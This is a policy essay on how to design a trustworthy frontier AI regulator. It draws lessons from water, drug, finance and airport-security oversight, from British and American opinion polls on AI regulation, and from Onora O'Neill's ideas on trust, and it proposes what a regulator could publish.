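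- Regulators or other independent bodies should decide what counts as evidence of safety. Drug companies can help to design the measures for a clinical trial, but the regulator has the final say.
- Two independent bodies can limit the damage if one of them becomes too close to the industry. In Britain one body decides whether a medicine is safe to sell, and another decides whether the health service should buy it.
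- A duty to promote growth or innovation can get in the way of safety. About two-thirds of drugs that get faster reviews turn out no better than existing treatments, and they have more safety problems.
- Regulators can't count on companies and users to report harm after a product goes on sale. About 90 per cent of bad reactions to medicines in Britain go unreported, and companies finished 47 per cent of the follow-up studies required for certain cancer drugs in Europe late or not at all.

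The last point is the most worrying for AI, because California and New York depend heavily on developers' own reports. Even in medicine, where doctors see the patients and the harm is often physical, most harm is never reported to the regulator. An AI regulator that waits for reports will therefore miss a lot, so it also needs its own testers.

### Littlechild's objection to a single regulator

Merging regulators, the most visible of the government's planned water reforms, may be among the least useful. Stephen Littlechild, an economist who was Britain's first electricity regulator after privatisation, argued in *How do you solve a problem like regulatory quangos?* (Daily Telegraph, 2025) that combining the water bodies would create a "super-regulator" without improving regulation. The new body would have the same problems on a larger scale, since it would still know too little about companies'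 costs and still have to balance customers' bills against protecting rivers.

The commission had some good reasons for a merger. No regulator has a complete view of the condition of the pipes, and Water UK complained that companies had to send more than 30 different reports on storm overflows to three public bodies in one year. A single regulator could fix these problems, but the existing regulators told the commission that they could fix them without merging, for example through a joint committee set up by law.

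Past reorganisations don't settle whether regulators should be merged. The communications regulator Ofcom replaced five bodies in 2003, after three years of preparation and at a cost of at least £80 million, and the National Audit Office thought the merger was done well. In 2013 the government split the financial regulator into two. Neither change suggests that the number of regulators matters as much as what they know and what they can do. A merger could also harm the Drinking Water Inspectorate, whose success may owe a lot to being small and having one clear job.

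Littlechild would rather have companies negotiate their plans with customers, environmental groups and other interested parties, with the regulator helping them agree. In Texas, the electricity company CenterPoint proposed spending $5.75 billion to make its network more resilient. After talks with cities, large industrial customers, a trade union and others, the plan fell to about $3.2 billion, and the state regulator then cut it by another $365 million. Scotland's water regulator has used the same approach for two of its price reviews.

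The Texas case is encouraging, but a cheaper plan isn't necessarily a better one. If the network needed the full $5.75 billion, the saving may leave customers worse off in the next hurricane. The parties also included companies such as Walmart, which can afford good advice. Residents of a small town downstream of a sewage works can't afford the same advice, and they know even less about the works than Ofwat does. Scottish Water is publicly owned, so it has no shareholders to gain from a generous settlement.

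Negotiation would work worse for frontier AI than for utilities, because the people a catastrophe would harm don't know in advance that they will be affected, and only a public body could negotiate for them. Littlechild's point about mergers applies much better. If Britain merged the AI Security Institute and several existing regulators into one large AI authority, it would be no better informed unless it also got access to models, more skilled testers and the power to act on what they found.

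### Comparing the designs

| Design | Failure it mainly counters | Strength of the evidence | Use in frontier AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water rules: random sampling points, early reporting of events, audits | Reliance on company data | Moderate: a long good record, but no controlled test, and weak on breakdowns in supply | Partial: incident reporting only |
| Auditors assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | Reliance on company data | Strong: a randomised experiment, though in one Indian state | None |
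| Frequent inspections paid for by companies | Information asymmetry and reliance on company data | Weak so far: many more visits, but unclear results | Partial: tests by the British institute, by agreement |
| Close supervision and stress tests | Information asymmetry | Moderate: American banks took fewer risks, but Silicon Valley Bank still failed | Partial: the British institute designs its own test scenarios |
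| Personal accountability for senior managers | Slow and weak punishment | Weak to moderate: favourable surveys, few penalties | Partial: the EU code asks who is responsible, without personal penalties |
| Industry levy with freedom over pay | Information asymmetry and capture | Moderate for hiring; per-decision fees may increase capture | Little: New York's office joins a department funded by levies |
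| Licensed verifiers chosen by the developer | Information asymmetry | Weak: Gujarat's similar system failed | Proposed, but not in the main AI laws |
| Merging regulators | Gaps between regulators, not one of the four failures | Weak: successful examples of both merging and splitting | The EU AI Office tests and enforces; Britain has no AI regulator |

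## What would make the public trust an AI regulator?

Large majorities in Britain and the United States want tougher rules on AI, but most people doubt their government can control it. Many people would therefore welcome a new AI regulator but have little confidence in its work at first.

### What people tell pollsters

The most careful British survey of public attitudes to AI comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) gives the main results. NatCen invited people from its randomly recruited panel, and 62 per cent of those invited took part, according to its report *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*.

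*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a later Ada Lovelace poll that dealt only with regulation. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) uses a YouGov survey that made people choose between opposing statements, because people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) report two recent American polls.

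| Poll and date | Adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, October–November 2024 | 3,513, UK | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
| Same survey | 3,513, UK | Is it important that government or regulators can stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm? | 88% yes |
| Parker, late 2025 | 1,928, UK | How important is independent regulation of AI? | 89% important, 1% "not at all" |
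| Stone, December 2025 | 2,911, UK | Should government have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, or trust companies to manage safety voluntarily? | 78% for the powers |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330, US | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140, US | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |

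The 72 per cent was up from 62 per cent two years earlier, and people have since become more worried about AI. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (2026) found that 38 per cent of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, compared with 25 per cent in August 2024.

Some reports of these polls claim more than the questions covered. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* described the 89 per cent as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. According to Parker, people said independent regulation was important, and in a separate answer 89 per cent backed a power to halt harmful AI. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* website presents Stone's 78 per cent as wanting real powers for the AI Security Institute "or similar", although the statement people chose mentions only the government. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) did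 ask about the institute, and 74 per cent supported making it a regulator, but ControlAI campaigns for that change.

In the 2024 survey, only 58 per cent said an independent regulator should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Younger adults were more likely to choose the companies themselves.

### Why support for a regulator is not trust in one

People who answer such questions can picture an ideal regulator that costs nothing and makes no mistakes, whereas an actual regulator has a budget, an appointed head and, before long, a record of failures. Support for regulating water companies has survived the loss of trust in Ofwat, which ministers want to replace with a stronger regulator.

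In Stone's survey, 85 per cent wanted strong laws on AI safety, but only 18 per cent had any trust in the government's ability to control AI, and 48 per cent had none. Stone sorted people into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the most alarmed group, a fifth of the population, 96 per cent wanted strong laws and 3 per cent trusted the government to control AI. In the most optimistic group, the figures were 69 and 41 per cent. Stone used trust to help define the groups, which explains part of the difference between them. Still, the pattern suggests that the people who most want strong laws will be the hardest to convince that anyone is enforcing them properly.

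Many people suspect regulatory capture. In Parker's poll, 84 per cent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. A civil servant in one of Stone's focus groups described government advisory bodies on AI as "heavily populated with people from the frontier labs".

Party loyalty also affects survey answers about trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and that share fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. An AI regulator that takes orders from a minister or president will probably gain and lose trust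 in the same way, however well it does its work.

People agree more about the need for caution with AI than about who should regulate it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 American voters wanted careful development but had no clear preference about who should oversee it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) measured these preferences in an experiment on 14,239 people in seven countries, including Britain and the United States. Participants saw pairs of imaginary AI policies and said which they preferred. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

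People chose safety-first policies about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, but putting government in charge instead of companies changed support by only about three points. People who distrusted their government were as keen on regulating AI as people who trusted their government. The policies concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so the results may not apply exactly to frontier models.

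The public may also blame a frontier AI regulator for harms outside its remit. In Stone's survey, 51 per cent were extremely concerned about fake photographs and videos, and 30 per cent about AI-made biological weapons. The main frontier AI laws deal with dangers like biological weapons but do little about fake images. Someone whose daughter is the victim of a deepfake won't be satisfied to hear that the AI regulator handles only catastrophes. Ofwat had the same problem with pollution. People will need to know where to complain about harms the regulator doesn't cover.

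### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, rather than to raise trust in general. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars for almost two decades. His clients would have been better off trusting him less.

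For O'Neill, trustworthiness always concerns a particular task rather than an institution in general. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's record suggests that people can rely on it to catch lead in tap water, but less so to make companies prepare for a breakdown at a treatment works.

Most people can't judge such things for themselves. O'Neill and Bardrick point out that many untrustworthy institutions have taken advantage of knowing more than the people who relied on them. O'Neill proposes that auditors, examiners and regulators do the checking and give everyone else a summary they can understand and use. A household can't test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon, but it can learn that independent testers tried to get it to, how hard they tried, and what happened. This helps only if the checkers are reliable. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill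 says that an audit which encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. Gujarat's factory audits were like this before the experiment.

O'Neill is also suspicious of polls on trust because, as she argues in the BBC essay *A Point of View*, they collect generic attitudes, which drop after a scandal and tend to recover once the headlines have gone. People also behave differently from what they tell pollsters. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill*, she says they may claim not to trust hospital consultants and still be "pretty cross" when an operation is delayed. AI fits this pattern, since 69 per cent of people in Stone's survey were concerned about its future and 60 per cent had used it.

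A regulator can't ignore its reputation. Whistleblowers are less likely to approach a regulator they don't trust, and ministers can abolish an unpopular one, as they are doing with Ofwat. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, Oxford professor Helen Margetts says that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in the institutions that regulate it. That is a correlation, and it may only reflect that some people are more trusting in general.

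### What experiments on regulators have found

Regulators start with more public trust than polls about "the government" suggest. In a survey of 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway, average trust in regulatory agencies was at or above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in every country. The researchers think this may be because people see agencies as more expert and impartial than politicians.

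In an experiment on enforcement, the same people read about agencies that treated rule-breakers differently. They tended to put more trust in a strict agency that punished offenders than in a more accommodating one. IDP's *O estilo de aplicação da lei influencia a confiança dos cidadãos*, a Brazilian summary of the study, explains why enforcement may matter so much to a regulator's image. Nobody sees the harm a regulator prevents, but its failures are easy to see and the media amplify them.

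An experiment with 1,546 people in the Netherlands tested whether openness about difficult decisions raises trust in regulators. It covered three agencies, which oversee financial markets, schools and health care, and each had to choose between punishing an offender and giving it another chance. Some people learned what the agency had decided, and some also learned how or why. Openness raised trust in two of the three agencies, and in some cases explaining the reasons raised it most.

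These experiments measure how people react to a paragraph they have just read, whereas a real regulator's reputation depends on years of news coverage. They give an AI regulator some reason to enforce visibly and explain itself, but they don't show that doing so would overcome the distrust that Stone's survey found.

### When openness makes a regulator look bad

In the water sector, trust fell as monitors revealed how often storm overflows spilled. This need not contradict the Dutch result, because the Dutch agencies were explaining a reasonable choice, while the monitors exposed a decades-old problem. O'Neill would want trust to fall when disclosure reveals a real failure.

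Trust can also fall when people mistake more checking for more danger. Suppose an AI regulator tests 20 models in its first year and finds serious flaws in five. The next year it tests 40 and finds serious flaws in eight. A newspaper could accurately report a 60 per cent rise in the number of models found with serious flaws, although the share has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The regulator should therefore publish the number of models tested beside the number found with serious flaws.

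The share of tested models that fail can mislead, because it will rise if the regulator picks suspicious models or gets better at testing. Testing a random sample of models in the same way each year would show the trend more fairly.

### What an AI regulator could publish

Publishing everything would be dangerous, but a regulator can say a lot about its work without giving anyone a recipe.

| Subject | What to publish | What to hold back |
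|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model and version, the dates, the kind of risk, how much access the testers had, and the overall result | Attack methods and technical details, some of them permanently |
| Access | What the regulator asked for and when, what it received, and the developer's reason for any refusal | The existence of a secret model, until its release or a fixed date |
| Enforcement | The rule at issue, the dates, the decision with reasons, and how much of any fine the company has paid | Evidence that could spoil a case, until the case ends |
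| The regulator's own mistakes | What went wrong, who was affected, and what has changed | Details that would help someone repeat the accident |

Publishing refusals of access would be the most useful change for the least risk. Suppose the regulator asked on 1 March for a version of a model without safeguards and received it on 20 March, and the model went on sale on 24 March. Anyone could see from those dates that the testers had only four days before the release, and a developer that expects the dates to be published has a reason to hand the model over sooner. The public knows about the British institute's 17 days without new American models only because the press found out.

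Test results are harder to publish safely, because even announcing that testers found a serious biological weakness in a named model shows criminals where to look. Computer security offers a partial solution. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, which company's product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. An AI regulator could do the same for most flaws, with longer delays for the most dangerous. This would not be safe for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies that other people already have.

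Developers should be able to correct factual errors and point out dangerous details before publication, but they shouldn't have a veto. Someone outside the regulator should check its decisions to keep information secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's spies, sees secret material and prints asterisks where it has cut text from a report, so readers at least know that something is missing.

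The regulator could also test its reports on the public before settling on a format. *Trust in a national anti-corruption agency* surveyed 3,000 French citizens and measured how information about the agency's record affected their view of it. An AI regulator could go further by showing one group a good record and another an invented bad one. If both groups were equally impressed, the report would be publicity and wouldn't help anyone judge the regulator.

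### Complaints and a say in the rules

In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 65 per cent said that a procedure for appealing against an AI's decision would make them more comfortable, and 61 per cent wanted more information about how AI had contributed to a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 people in Britain read about governments using AI for tax, welfare and bail decisions. Trust in government fell when people were told about problems such as decisions that were hard to understand or challenge. The experiment was about governments using AI, but people may well lose trust in a regulator that nobody can question, too.

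Research on the police and courts also suggests that a fair hearing matters. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly tended to see those authorities as more legitimate, even if they hadn't got the result they wanted.

The EU's AI Act gives the public only a weak way to complain about general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model have the right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. Members of the public can complain to national authorities, but those authorities don't enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Letting everyone complain to the AI Office would bring in many minor complaints, such as those about rude chatbots, and staff would have to sort them. But it would also give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from developers, much as customers' complaints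 about brown water help the Drinking Water Inspectorate check on water companies. The regulator should have to answer serious complaints by a deadline and give reasons when it takes no action.

Giving the public a say in the rules is harder to do well. Half of those in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. Inviting comments doesn't necessarily fix this. For the 2024 price review, Ofwat required every water company to hold public sessions where customers could challenge its plan, yet trust in the companies kept falling. Most customers probably never heard of the sessions, so this is weak evidence on whether such sessions build trust.

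A panel of randomly chosen members of the public could do more if it dealt with questions that have no technical answer. Experts can estimate whether a month's delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority on how much delay is worth accepting to reduce it. The regulator could reject the panel's advice, but it should have to explain why publicly. Otherwise, the panel could easily become another way of making the regulator look good.

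### Rules for show

Some people think that public pressure will produce visible rules that do little. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused in the autumn of 2026 to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The worry is reasonable, because if prevented harm is invisible and punishment raises trust, a regulator that wants to be popular has an incentive to announce large fines and spend less on careful testing. Ofwat's record fine on Thames Water made headlines in May 2025, but the company may not pay most of it until 2030.

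Airport security is a well-known example of how safety checks can reassure people without protecting them much. In 2015 news leaked that undercover testers from the American government had got mock explosives or weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers had been queuing for years for these checks, and many of them presumably found them reassuring. A law that made every chatbot display a safety warning might have a similar effect, as might a licence that developers could get by filling in a form.

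Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* describes O'Neill's objection that intrusive oversight can stop competent people from doing their jobs. If an AI regulator's few skilled testers spent their days completing detailed returns for ministers, the regulator would be easier to audit but worse at finding dangerous models.

But governments can give false reassurance without passing any law. At the same event, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

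The public's demands are mostly substantive. Parker's poll found 82 per cent support for mandatory safety testing, and both Ada Lovelace surveys found overwhelming support for a power to stop harmful products. Such powers could matter in an emergency, but politicians may grant them without funding the staff needed to use them.

Testing revealed the airport screeners' weakness. An AI regulator could test itself the same way, by having an outside team plant known flaws in models and checking how many its own testers find. Publishing the results each year, including the bad ones, would give people better grounds for trusting or distrusting the regulator than any opinion poll.
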